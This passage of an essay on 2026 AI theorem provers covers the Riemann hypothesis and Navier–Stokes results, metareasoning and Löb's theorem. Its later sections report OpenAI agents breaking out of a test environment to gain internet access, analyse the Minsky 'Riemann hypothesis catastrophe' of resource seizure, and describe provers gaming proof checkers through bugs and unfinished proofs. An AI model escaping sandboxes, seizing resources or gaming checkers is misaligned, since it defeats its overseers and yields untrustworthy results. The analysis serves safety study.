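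People and the model then wrote up the arguments together, and afterwards the model translated each one into Lean. AlphaProof relies on Lean at every step of its search, whereas Astra's arguments existed before the model formalized them, so Lean served mainly to verify them. A system that works this way has to predict for itself what follows from what, at least while it is looking for the argument. It therefore needs a better model of mathematics than AlphaProof does, though not necessarily a better model of anything else.

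### About sixty copies of Claude

Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of how a model found a result. The Riemann zeta function has infinitely many zeros that affect the distribution of the primes, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all of them lie on a certain line. In August, before anyone had proved the hypothesis, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and Sumner asked it to try again.

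Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are copies of the model started by another copy to do part of the task. They ran 2,400 computer commands and wrote hundreds of Python programs, many to test ideas against known zeros. Over the two sessions, the model produced 31 million tokens. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros are on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%.

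The core of the argument is simple enough to sketch. Several zeros can coincide, and the number that do so at a point is called the multiplicity, m. Let N be the total number of zeros up to some height, counted with multiplicity. In 1973, Hugh Montgomery assumed the Riemann hypothesis and showed that the sum of m² over the distinct zeros is at most about (4/3)N. Now consider 2m − m². It equals 1 when m is 1, 0 when m is 2, and a negative number when m is larger. Adding it up over the distinct zeros can't give more than the number of zeros with multiplicity 1, so

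number of zeros with m = 1 ≥ Σ(2m − m²) ≥ 2N − (4/3)N = (2/3)N

Montgomery needed the Riemann hypothesis because his calculation can go wrong if some zeros are off the line. *More Than Two Thirds of the Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function* (Claude, 2026) replaces the inequality with a similar one about matrices. In the matrix version, zeros off the line come in recognizable pairs, so the proof can allow for them. The proof gives the same two thirds without assuming the hypothesis, and a small refinement raises this to 67.2%. Most of the other parts of the proof came from papers mathematicians had already published.

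According to the paper's appendix, Claude gave 23 subagents different approaches to try at the start of the second session. Each had to write out its reasoning, name the first step it couldn't justify, and test its method on similar functions for which the Riemann hypothesis is false. A method that also "proves" the hypothesis for those functions must be wrong. Most of the ideas failed quickly.

One subagent, trying to put an upper limit on a certain count, reported that this couldn't work but that a related count seemed to show at least half the zeros are on the line. The copy of Claude in charge replied that this was probably a mistake, since mathematicians had needed decades to reach 41.6%. It sent the argument to three reviewers, which couldn't see one another's work, and told each to look for a particular flaw. They found none. Sumner asked whether the figure could go higher, and a new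 subagent found the inequality that gives two thirds.

Two Anthropic mathematicians studied the proof, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, read the paper. Claude also worked with another employee on a Lean version. Sumner contributed little mathematics. His messages were mostly encouragement such as "keep going", although his question about a higher figure led to the final result. The model chose both the methods and the theorem, since Sumner had asked for something else, and this goes a little beyond proving a statement that someone supplies.

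### Ten thousand agents, then hundreds of proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that it can, and included a written proof and a Lean version. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* reports that the flow in the proof is subject to a smooth external force, and that roughly 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. Business Today repeats The Guardian's estimate that the effort cost $15 million.

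Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". How much the solution relied on human work is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and he announced their progress 12 hours before OpenAI's release. Scientific American reports his allegation that rumours of their method reached OpenAI, whose researchers then used a single prompt to complete the solution. OpenAI denied all the allegations.

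The dispute matters here because a hint can greatly shorten a search. In the earlier example of a 50-step proof with 20 options at each step, revealing the first 25 steps reduces the number of possible sequences from about 10^65 to about 10^33. Even without any leak, OpenAI's researchers had some reason to think the problem was within reach. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that the company started its effort amid rumours that Anthropic was about to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result of their own.

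OpenAI's October release is better evidence of what a model can do without expert guidance. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that OpenAI gave about 4,000 problems to its agents, which solved at least 372 within weeks. The problems came from every part of mathematics, and many had defeated experts for decades. No human mathematician has done anything comparable, so if most of the proofs are right, the agents are superhuman at proving given statements.

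The success rate was still only about 9%. OpenAI hasn't released data on which problems its agents failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell whether the failures have something in common, such as a need for new definitions. It published formal proofs in Lean for 127 of the 372 solved problems and the agents' reasoning for only ten. Many of the papers are over 100 pages long, and mathematicians may need years to work out what is in them.

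The release also suggests that most problems don't require huge numbers of agents. The average solution took about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models. The Navier–Stokes effort, by contrast, may have used up to 880,000 agent-hours, if all the agents ran the whole time. Running thousands of copies seems to be a way to tackle the hardest problems.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

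A human expert played the clearest part in the most famous result, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from the letter in which Alpöge explained who did what.

The proof descends from an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, which establishes a version of the Riemann hypothesis for a simpler kind of number system. Stepanov's argument depends on multiplicity, and a counterpart is hard to find for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked together in a toy version of the problem, and he guided the work to a setting where the combination might succeed. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. He gave the example of a construction made of a chain of steps, each imitating multiplicity.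 Claude proposed that the chain should have √X steps for a sum of length X. He said there were tens of such moments.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check this account in detail, because Alpöge hasn't released his prompts or said how much computing power he used. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement also didn't say which version of Claude he used. Claude clearly wasn't working on its own, so the proof shows what a leading mathematician and a general model can do together. We don't know whether the model could have found the first ideas, or whether Alpöge could have finished without it.

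The evidence that the proof is correct has grown stronger since the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the 17 million lines to about 76,000, and that independent checks by two mathematicians at other institutions went well. Nobody had documented a serious error by about the end of November, according to *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* on the Czech technology site Root.cz. However, human experts had not yet reviewed the whole argument. Axiom Math, a company, had meanwhile announced an extension to a wider family of functions, but its Lean code assumes three statements from the literature, and someone still has to confirm that they match the published theorems. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication and then a wait of at least two years before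 it awards the prize.

### Did the general knowledge help?

Today, a company that trains the most capable model it can and then uses it for mathematics gets a system that can also discuss the weather, write software and draft a persuasive letter. Bilal thought superhuman theorem proving requires a model of the physical world, so he has a good case if he means that systems capable of it will have such a model by default.

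It is unclear whether theorem proving needs all that general knowledge. Companies have a commercial reason to build general models, since far more customers want help with programming and office work than with number theory. Once a company has paid for such a model, it can try it on open problems cheaply. Astra's ten results cost $2,000 in total. As far as outsiders can tell, nobody has spent as much on a model trained only on mathematics as companies have spent on general models.

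General models would probably hold most of the records even if knowing about weather and letters contributed nothing to proving theorems, because they got most of the money and computing power. Their records are therefore little evidence that general knowledge helps. The evidence from human mathematicians had the same weakness.

Model size is a plausible alternative explanation. In the tests on nine Erdős problems, a simple loop worked with Gemini 3.1 Pro but solved nothing with smaller language models. Those models were general too, so generality alone wasn't enough. AlphaProof, which also failed on its own, has only 3 billion parameters. Nobody knows how well a purely mathematical model would do if it were as large as the leading general models and had as much training.

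The August run suggests which parts of a general model's knowledge were useful. Claude's subagents read published papers in English, combined ideas from several of them, wrote Python programs and exchanged written criticism. They also downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already proved the result. A prover that worked only in Lean couldn't have done most of this, because much of the research literature exists only in prose.

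But a developer could train a model on mathematical papers, textbooks and code, and leave out novels, news and conversations. The training data would cover what a lemma is and how mathematicians argue, but very little about everyday life. The resulting model might still be able to do everything the subagents did. The record gives good reason to doubt that formal proofs alone are enough training data for research at this level, but much less reason to think that a prover needs information about everyday life.

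Knowledge of the physical world would perhaps be most likely to help with Navier–Stokes, since the equations describe real fluids. A model that had read about whirlpools and jets might make better guesses about where a singularity could form. But the proof can't rely on how water behaves, and a model could also get such guesses by solving the equations numerically.

### Does success in mathematics carry over?

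When Alpöge released his proof, Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, he predicted that the same methods would make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. He compared the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which isn't immediately deadly but shows that the production line works.

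*Understanding AI* raises the opposite possibility, that the kind of intelligence behind the proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and programming. In that case, AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The two views are closer than they seem, because Yudkowsky's prediction is about things people can test. Claude could try 650 ideas about the Riemann hypothesis and discard them all with little harm, but a wedding planner can't hold hundreds of weddings to test whether caterers are punctual. No program can certify a seating plan the way Lean certifies a proof, because whether the plan works depends on how the guests feel about one another. The statement of a theorem also contains everything needed to judge a proof of it, while a planner has to find out what the couple want. If these differences explain why AI advanced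 so quickly in mathematics, superhuman mathematics could arrive well before AI can do most people's jobs.

One weakness of this argument is that Aletheia and the August version of Claude made much of their progress by criticizing prose arguments without Lean. Engineers, lawyers and scientists do this too, so the skill may be useful in fields that have no proof checker. It probably works best in mathematics, where a critic can point to a definite mistake and others can confirm it, but the difference between mathematics and other fields is one of degree.

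A little evidence suggests that the models' abilities are uneven. When someone asked Claude how likely a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was within a 40-day window, it put the chance at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz points out that the answer didn't account for the possibility that the question itself might be a sign that a proof already existed. Human forecasters also did badly. Forecasters on the site Metaculus were predicting a proof in about 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that one might come by 2050.

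General models learn about people and about proofs during the same training. A model that handles both well may have learned each from separate examples, without its skill in mathematics helping it understand people. So even if the models behind these results are also excellent at planning weddings, that wouldn't confirm Yudkowsky's older argument that learning mathematics brings other abilities with it.

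## Must a prover model its own computation and resources?

A prover that can't try everything has to choose what to try next, based on how long each attempt will take and how likely it is to work. Both depend on the prover as well as on the mathematics, since a small program may fail with an approach that works easily for a larger one. So a prover with no model of the physical world may still need a model of itself. This matters for whether provers could be harmless, because information about the computer a prover runs on is also information about the physical world.

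### Deciding what to compute

Metareasoning means deciding which computations to do next, and when to stop, by their expected benefit and cost. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out the standard theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). They treat a computation as something a system can choose to do, like any other action. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of its value, which for a single computation c comes to

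value of c = expected improvement in the decision − cost of c

The full definition also counts the further computations that c makes worthwhile. When no computation has a positive value, the system should stop thinking and act. The theory assumes that computations have no effects outside the system, so thinking never brings a reward in itself and always carries a penalty.

Suppose a prover has two approaches to a theorem. Approach A works with probability 0.3 and takes 10 hours. Approach B works with probability 0.1 and takes 2 hours. The prover will try both if it has to, and whether one works doesn't affect the other. If it starts with B, it spends 2 hours, and nine times out of ten it then needs another 10 hours for A:

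B first: 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 hours

A first: 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 11.4 hours

Suppose a prover has two independent approaches to a problem and will try the second if the first fails. Approach A takes 10 hours and has a 30% chance of working, while approach B takes 2 hours and has a 10% chance. The chance of finding a proof is 37% in either order, but starting with B saves 24 minutes on average. In general, the prover should start with the approach that has the higher probability of success per hour, which is 0.05 for B and 0.03 for A. The only self-knowledge this requires is an estimate of how long each approach will take and how likely it is to work.

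To decide when to stop, the prover also needs a value for the proof. If the proof is worth 25 hours of computing, the expected net value of trying B is 0.1 × 25 − 2 = 0.5 hours, and that of trying A is 0.3 × 25 − 10 = −2.5 hours. The prover should therefore try B and stop if it fails. Mathematics doesn't determine the figure of 25, which depends on how much somebody wants the proof. Developers often avoid the question by setting a time limit.

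More detailed self-knowledge can improve the plan. Suppose A has a probability of 0.25 of succeeding in the first 4 hours and only another 0.05 in the last 6. The best plan is now to run A for 4 hours, switch to B, and go back to A if B fails. This takes 4 + 0.75 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 6 = 9.55 hours on average, compared with 9.65 hours for starting with B and then running A. The better plan saves only six minutes, so it isn't worth looking for if the prover needs ten minutes to find it.

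This problem gets worse as the number of options grows. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than the original problem. They also describe a chess program that ignores how long it thinks and finds the right move, but may take 10^50 times too long. An approach between these extremes usually works better than either. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), planners that choose the computation with the greatest immediate benefit have beaten planners that do no metareasoning.

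Russell and Subramanian propose judging the whole program instead of each decision it makes. A program is "bounded-optimal" if no other program would do better on the same machine and the same range of tasks. Such a program may do no metareasoning. For example, a programmer who knows the probabilities and times for A and B can write "try B, then A" without including those figures in the program. Russell and Wefald had earlier shown a similar way to do parts of the metareasoning in advance. So a prover can benefit from its designers' knowledge of its computation without containing that knowledge itself, as long as its problems resemble the ones they planned for.

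### From a timetable to self-awareness

A program's model of itself can range from almost nothing to the kind of knowledge that would worry Yudkowsky. Programs that follow a fixed schedule need the least. Many game-playing programs look one move ahead, then two, then three, until their time runs out, and Levin's search also divides its time by a fixed rule. These programs don't need to learn anything about how well they are doing.

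A fixed schedule works well when there are few options. A prover that switches between two methods every hour takes at most about twice as long as it would with the better method alone. With 650 methods, it could take 650 times as long. Claude tried 650 ideas in its first session on the Riemann hypothesis, and with that many, knowing which ideas deserve more time helps a lot.

A prover can get this information by measuring its success rates, which only requires a record of what it tried, how many steps each attempt took, and whether it worked. AlphaProof's scheduling program keeps a similar record for its practice problems. The prover can measure effort in search steps instead of hours, so it doesn't need a clock or any information about the speed of its processor.

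The difficult part is deciding which past attempts are relevant. AlphaProof, for example, was much better at algebra than at combinatorics. If it had used its overall average to plan its time, it would have stopped too early on some problems and too late on others. A better estimate has to account for the type of problem, and perhaps for how similar attempts failed. This mostly requires knowledge about mathematics, along with a record of the prover's own results.

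A richer self-model includes awareness of gaps in one's own argument. When a prover works in Lean, the checker lists what remains to be proved, so the prover doesn't have to notice the gaps itself. When it writes in prose, a gap can look just like a finished step. If each step of a 50-step argument is right with probability 0.98, the whole argument is right only 36% of the time. If the prover can find and repair 90% of its mistakes, each step is right with probability 0.998, and the whole argument is right about 90% of the time. In a three-step argument, the same skill would only raise the figure from 94% to 99%.

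This is one reason to expect the ability to find gaps to matter more as proofs get longer. The mathematician in Schoenfeld's videos had this ability, and in its August run, Anthropic tried to ensure it by making each copy of Claude name the first step it couldn't justify. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies metareasoning to language models more generally. It contrasts a driver who must react at once to an obstacle with someone choosing a retirement investment, who should think slowly. A prover that can tell a doubtful step from a routine one can likewise save its slow thinking for the doubtful one.

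The richest self-model includes the knowledge that one is a program running on a machine. A prover might know that it will crash if it uses more than 80 gigabytes of memory, that it can start copies of itself, or that someone will end the run at midnight. This is useful if the prover has to manage its own jobs, as Claude did when it coordinated about 60 subagents. But much of this knowledge can take the form of a list of how much of a resource budget each action uses. Knowing that one more worker would use 5 units is enough to decide whether to start one, even if the prover doesn't know whether the worker is a program or a person.

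Hard mathematics therefore clearly rewards a prover for estimating its chances of success well and for finding gaps. It gives less reward for knowing about the machine it runs on, and perhaps none if a separate program manages the memory and the copies. AlphaProof is divided this way, as is the design Yudkowsky described.

Even these useful kinds of self-knowledge can be poor in a very good prover. In the August run, the copy of Claude in charge thought the argument that led to the new record was probably a mistake, but it had the argument reviewed anyway. This was sensible in terms of metareasoning. Suppose it gave the argument a 5% chance of being right and expected a review to use a thousandth of the computing power that a new record would justify. The chance of a record would then justify 50 times the computing power the review needed. A prover can get by with a bad estimate of its own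 ability if it checks surprising results, using little computing power, instead of throwing them away.

### Can a prover assume that its proofs are right?

A prover doesn't need to assume that whatever it proves is true, though this might also seem necessary. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem showing that a formal system becomes useless if it makes this assumption about itself.

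Let T be a consistent system of axioms and rules that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, such as ZF. A proof in T is a string of symbols, and T can reason about strings by encoding them as numbers. So T can express the claim "T proves P", which logicians write as □P. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

Here □P → P means "if T proves P, then P is true". Let P be Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If T could prove □P → P, it could prove the conjecture itself without any further work on primes. If T could also prove the same implication for the conjecture's negation, it could prove the negation too. A system that proves this implication for every statement therefore proves contradictions, and from a contradiction it can prove anything.

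The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself.

1. A method due to Kurt Gödel produces a sentence S that T proves to be equivalent to □S → P. In words, S is equivalent to "if T proves S, then P".
2. Suppose T proves S. Then T also proves □S → P, because the two are equivalent. T can also check its proof of S, so it proves □S. From these two results it proves P. So □S implies □P, and T can carry out this reasoning itself.
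3. We assumed that T proves □P → P. Together with step 2, this means that T proves □S → P.
4. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so T has now proved S. By checking that proof, T proves □S.
5. From □S and □S → P, T proves P.

A prover can use what it has proved without also proving that everything its axioms imply is true. For example, in the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, we can use the lemma about even squares as soon as we have proved it. Likewise, once Lean has accepted a lemma, a prover can use it in later proofs, and no step requires the prover to prove that its own reasoning is sound.

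Löb's theorem also allows other kinds of trust. A stronger system can include an axiom that everything T proves about whole numbers is true, as long as it has no such axiom about its own theorems. A prover can also prove that a narrower program is reliable. For example, it might prove in Lean that a short program never accepts a wrong colouring of the numbers from 1 to 7,824, and then run the program instead of writing out every case. And a person can be 99.9% confident in ZF because mathematicians have used it for a century without finding a contradiction. A prover's record of its success rates is the same kind of evidence.

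Löb's theorem causes more trouble for an AI that must prove a new version of itself will be reliable before rewriting itself. If the new version reasons from the same axioms, the old one would have to prove that those axioms can be trusted, which it can't do. People building a self-improving AI may have to solve or avoid this problem, but those building a system to prove given statements don't.

### The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe

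So far, the prover has treated its computing resources as fixed, but in a well-known thought experiment it tries to acquire more. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, suggested that a machine built to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a version in which the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the case as an example of "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI puts most resources into infrastructure at our expense.

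The argument needs roughly these premises:

1. The machine chooses actions by how much they raise its chance of ever proving the hypothesis.
2. More computation raises that chance.
3. The machine can do things besides taking proof steps, such as sending messages or running programs.
4. It knows that computation comes from physical hardware, that matter can become more hardware, and what it would have to do to bring this about.
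5. It cares about nothing that outweighs the gain, and nobody can stop it.

Only the premise about hardware needs a model of the physical world. A prover could confirm the separate premise, that more computation helps, from its own records. AlphaProof's results, for example, improved when it searched for longer. A prover could use such results to estimate how much a thousand times more computation would help, and still have no information about where computation comes from or even that hardware exists.

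A prover that has seen only mathematics seems unable to work out whether it is in a simulation by experimenting with its own electronics. One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* thought an AI could do this, but another replied that it would depend on the AI knowing what real-world physics to expect. If a certain calculation always takes 3 seconds longer than the prover expects, the cause could be a slow disk or a rule somebody wrote into a simulation, and none of its theorems would help it tell which.

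General language models already know where computation comes from, because they have read about data centres. Some have also sought resources. In July 2026, OpenAI gave its agents hacking tasks that turned out to be impossible to solve legitimately, and hundreds of them broke out of the test environment. Ajeya Cotra, an outside researcher who investigated, said the agents had worked hard to get better internet access, partly because they thought it might be generally useful. They weren't doing mathematics, and they didn't take over anything on the scale of a planet. But a model with that much knowledge and access could seek resources in the same way while working on a theorem.

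A prover might seek more hardware simply to finish a proof sooner. The expected time for the prover with approaches A and B is 11 hours, which a computer ten times as fast would cut to 1.1 hours. If the prover could rent one after an hour of paperwork, and only time mattered, renting would save almost 9 hours. The same calculation that led it to start with B would lead it to rent the computer, provided that renting was among its options and it had the relevant facts. If a faster computer would take a year to build, the prover would finish sooner by using the hardware it has. *Superintelligence 12* notes that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to achieve should make big investments less attractive.

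Bostrom doubted that we could avoid the catastrophe by giving the machine a limited goal. An AI with the goal of making only ten paperclips can always spend more resources checking that there really are ten. Likewise, a machine that has proved the Riemann hypothesis might keep building computers to recheck the proof.

A penalty on computation could solve this, but only if it also reflects the harm the machine does to others. Suppose the proof is worth a million hours of computing and the remaining chance of a mistake is one in a billion. Removing all doubt would then be worth a thousandth of an hour, or 3.6 seconds, so a check that takes a minute isn't worth doing. Some of the commenters similarly argued that a sensible design would settle for a good enough answer. In Minsky's story, though, most of the harm falls on the people whose resources the machine takes, and a penalty based only on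 the machine's own computing time would leave that out.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a different objection, which *Superintelligence 12* quotes. He asked why intelligent robots would want to depose their masters, since "being smart is not the same as wanting something". This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence brings a lust for power, but the machine in this story takes over the planet only as a means to a proof. His point works better against the premise that a machine able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would care about proving it by any available means. Alpöge and Claude found a proof in 2026 without taking over the planet.

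### A chess program that runs out of memory

A prover without a model of the physical world could still learn to seize resources, contrary to what the premise about hardware suggests. In an online discussion of whether AIs pursue goals, someone pointed out that superhuman chess programs don't try to kill other programs on the computer to get more resources. A commenter replied with a story in which a program like AlphaZero learns to do that.

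A chess program needs memory to store the positions it explores. Programmers normally limit how much it can use, but they may forget to or set the limit wrongly. When a Linux computer runs out of memory, the operating system shuts down a program to free some, and the program it shuts down isn't always the one that caused the problem. The commenter had seen this happen, to his annoyance.

Now suppose the chess program explores unusually many moves early in a game, the memory runs out, and Linux shuts down another program. The chess program can use the freed memory to search more deeply for the rest of the game, so it judges positions more accurately and wins more often. Because training strengthens whatever leads to wins, the program may learn over many games to search broadly until Linux shuts down another program, and then to search deeply. It has no information about other programs, not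 even that they exist, and learns only that searching broadly works well in some positions.

The commenter acknowledged that this might not happen in AlphaZero, where the benefit could be too small to distinguish from chance. It would be more likely in a program whose neural network directly controls how the search expands. He also mentioned a similar real case, in which a program that had evolved to play a version of noughts and crosses learned to make the board so large that its opponents crashed.

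The same could happen to a prover, since proof search also stores huge numbers of positions. The theory of metareasoning doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that computations have no effects outside the system. Every real computation uses memory and electricity that something else might have used. A system can therefore affect the physical world, and even learn to benefit from those effects, without having a model of it. So a prover with no model of its computer may still affect the rest of that computer.

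However, unlike Minsky's machine, the chess program has to stumble on the useful behaviour during training. It can do so because a single accident brings an immediate reward. If the accident happens in one game out of a hundred, the program has about 100 chances to learn from it in 10,000 games. But if a plan takes ten separate steps, each as unlikely as that accident, and brings no reward until the last one, the program would need about 10^20 games to stumble on it once. Turning a planet into computers takes far more than ten steps. A system with a model of the world could plan those steps without having tried them, but the chess program has no such model. If someone changed how Linux chooses which program to shut down, the chess program's trick might stop working, and it couldn't work out why.

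Another participant thought the story showed the importance of details rather than general theories about goals. A programmer can prevent the problem by putting a firm limit on the program's memory or changing how the network controls the search. This makes the problem much easier to solve than that of a machine that plans to get around its limits, but the programmer has to think of memory in the first place. A mathematical proof that the chess program's code is correct might not help, because the trouble occurs in the operating system.

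### Would a prover come to model itself by accident?

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a system would acquire a richer self-model than anyone intended. Ngo thought one could build an AI that solves scientific problems but has very little self-awareness, meaning knowledge that it is an AI and that people are training it. He said that practically every organism has a deeply built-in ability to model itself, and he took this as a sign that an AI was very unlikely to develop this ability by chance, without strong pressure from its training. He admitted that he wasn't sure how to argue for this without knowing more about the general problem-solving patterns Yudkowsky had in mind.

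Yudkowsky distinguished between whether an AI has to model itself as part of the world to do science and whether developers might build one that is very close to modelling itself and could easily start by accident. He thought this accident was especially likely if self-modelling was "even slightly useful" for its training tasks. People might not notice, because it would happen somewhere among the network's billions of numbers.

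He also suggested that part of what science requires may be inseparable from mathematics. He said that people doing mathematics, like scientists, work out what caused their observations. A mathematician who arrives at 5 = 7 has to consider whether her assumption was false or she copied a line wrongly. A prover faces a small version of this problem when Lean rejects a step, because the step may be invalid or Lean may have run out of time while checking it. A prover that can't tell the difference will abandon some good ideas. But Lean reports when it has run out of time, so the prover only has to learn to try something simpler after that message, which doesn't require a model of itself as a program running on a computer.

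The two men's claims are closer than they sound. If a self-model is even slightly useful in training, then training pushes the system weakly towards it. So they disagree mainly about how strong the push must be for the system to learn one, and that probably depends on which kind of self-model they mean. Estimates of its own success are very useful to a prover, and Ngo could accept that a prover will learn to make them. But a prover that receives a position in Lean and returns a tactic would gain little from knowing that people are training it.

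The chess story illustrates Yudkowsky's point that training can reinforce a small advantage its designers never thought of. But the program learns only what that advantage requires, which is when to search broadly, and it has no training incentive to learn about operating systems. This fits Ngo's expectation, though it is only a story, and for a larger network with more varied tasks, one general fact about its computer might be easier to learn than a hundred separate tricks.

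Developers could test whether a prover has learned about its own computer by training it on machines with different amounts of memory and checking whether it searches differently on each when given the same theorem. AlphaProof's network would probably show no difference, because its only input is the current position, which contains no direct information about the machine. A prover that can see how long its last attempt took has more information about the machine to learn from.

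A general language model can learn that it is a program without the accident Yudkowsky described. Its training data contains many descriptions of language models, the companies that train them and the computers they run on, so it can learn this fact the same way it learns that whales are mammals, whether or not the fact ever helps it prove a theorem.

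## Must a prover model the proof checker?

Provers such as AlphaProof learn from the attempts that Lean accepts, so training strengthens whatever makes acceptance more likely. That is mostly logic, but Lean is also software, and software has bugs. "Modelling the checker" can therefore mean learning the rules of inference, or learning how Lean itself behaves, including where it fails to enforce those rules.

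Any practical prover needs the rules in some form, or it would waste most of its attempts on invalid steps. It doesn't have to store them all itself if it can try each step in Lean, as AlphaProof does.

A prover with no information about Lean's bugs is at no disadvantage in finding valid proofs, because a valid proof is valid whether or not Lean would also accept some invalid ones.

### Where a wrong proof can get through

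A proof checker could have a bug that makes it examine only the first proof in a pair. Someone could claim "2 + 2 = 4, and the Riemann hypothesis is true", prove the first half, and write nonsense for the second. The checker would accept the pair, and taking its second half would give a "proof" of the Riemann hypothesis. The same trick would "prove" any other statement, including false ones.

In Lean, a bug like this would have to be in the kernel, the small piece of code that makes the final check. A proof that depends on the bug would probably fail in an independently written checker.

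The larger program around the kernel also reports the result, and the kernel can't correct a misleading report. Lean lets authors mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry" or add their own axioms, which is convenient while they are working. A training program that didn't check for these gaps and axioms would count unfinished proofs as finished, even with a perfect kernel.

The result depends on the statement of the theorem just as much as on the software. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the claim that there are infinitely many odd numbers with the claim that there are infinitely many primes. If someone means one and writes the other, Lean will correctly accept a proof of what they wrote. Running more checkers won't help, because they will all check the same statement.

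### What training selects

Training on accepted proofs rewards a prover for any proof the checker accepts, even if the proof is wrong. A good checker almost always judges proofs of easy problems correctly, but the same checker can be wrong more often on hard problems.

Let p be the chance that an attempt produces a valid proof, and let q be the chance that it produces an invalid proof that the checker accepts. Then

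invalid share of accepted proofs = q / (p + q)

To illustrate the formula with made-up numbers, if p is 1 in 1,000 and q is 1 in 100,000, a million attempts produce about 1,000 valid proofs and 10 invalid ones that pass, so the invalid share is about 1%. On harder problems, p might fall to 1 in a million. The bug in the crude checker works equally well on every theorem, so q could stay the same. A million attempts would then produce about one valid proof and 10 invalid ones, for an invalid share of about 91%.

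The problem can then spread back to easier theorems. Suppose training on these results makes the trick 100 times as common, raising q to 1 in 1,000. On the original theorems, where p is also 1 in 1,000, half the accepted proofs would be invalid.

If an independent second checker accepts only one in a thousand of the invalid proofs that pass the first, q falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million, and the invalid share on the hard problems falls from 91% to about 1%. Developers can also look for bugs by giving the prover statements they know are false. For these statements p is zero, so any accepted proof reveals a fault.

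This arithmetic doesn't assume that the prover has a model of the checker. The prover may find a trick by chance, and training will make it more common, as in the story of the chess program that learned to use up its computer's memory. Checkers have accepted faulty proofs from trained systems, but that alone doesn't show that those systems represented the checker as a program that could fail.

### A habit or a model?

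Suppose a prover trained with the crude checker writes nonsense in the second half of every difficult pair. This may be merely a habit that training reinforced, or the prover may contain the information that the checker skips the second half and use it to choose what to write.

Researchers could find out by switching to a checker that skips the first half instead, and giving the prover the new checker's source code but no training with it. A prover with only a habit would keep putting nonsense in the second half, and its proofs would fail. A prover that could infer the checker's behaviour from its code might move the nonsense to the first half on its first attempt. The new checker would have to be unlike any in training, because a prover trained with both kinds could have learned two habits and a cue for switching between them.

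Another test is to tell the prover that a stricter checker will recheck its proofs later. If it then submits fewer faulty proofs, without having been trained under that condition, it probably represents the difference between a valid proof and one that a particular checker accepts. The test works only on a prover that can read the message, which AlphaProof's network can't.

Researchers could also test whether the network's internal activity differs between valid proofs and invalid ones that the checker accepts. A consistent difference would show that the network has some information about validity beyond the checker's verdict, but not that it uses this information to get invalid proofs accepted.

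General language models are more likely than narrow provers to pass such tests, because they have read bug reports and can analyse source code. A prover trained only on formal proofs has no comparable source of information about the software, so it could learn that certain strings pass but would have little reason to learn that they pass because of a bug in a program.

### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof

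An AI can satisfy a bug-free checker without doing what people wanted. In October, Bastounis and colleagues showed that the argument in OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes differs from the one in the accompanying paper. Readers might reasonably have assumed that Lean had checked the paper's argument, because OpenAI described the code as a formalization of the paper's results.

One mismatch is in a lemma about an equation NG = F, where N is a certain combination of derivatives and F and G are smooth functions. The lemma limits the size of G in terms of the size of F. If we write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest value reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order m, the two versions are:

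Paper: ‖G‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖G‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here C and K are constants that may depend on m. The Lean version is weaker because it needs a limit on one more derivative of F. The two versions differ because their proofs add up different infinite series. The other mismatch the team describes in detail is in a bound involving the fluid's pressure. The Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different method, and the two bounds are hard to compare.

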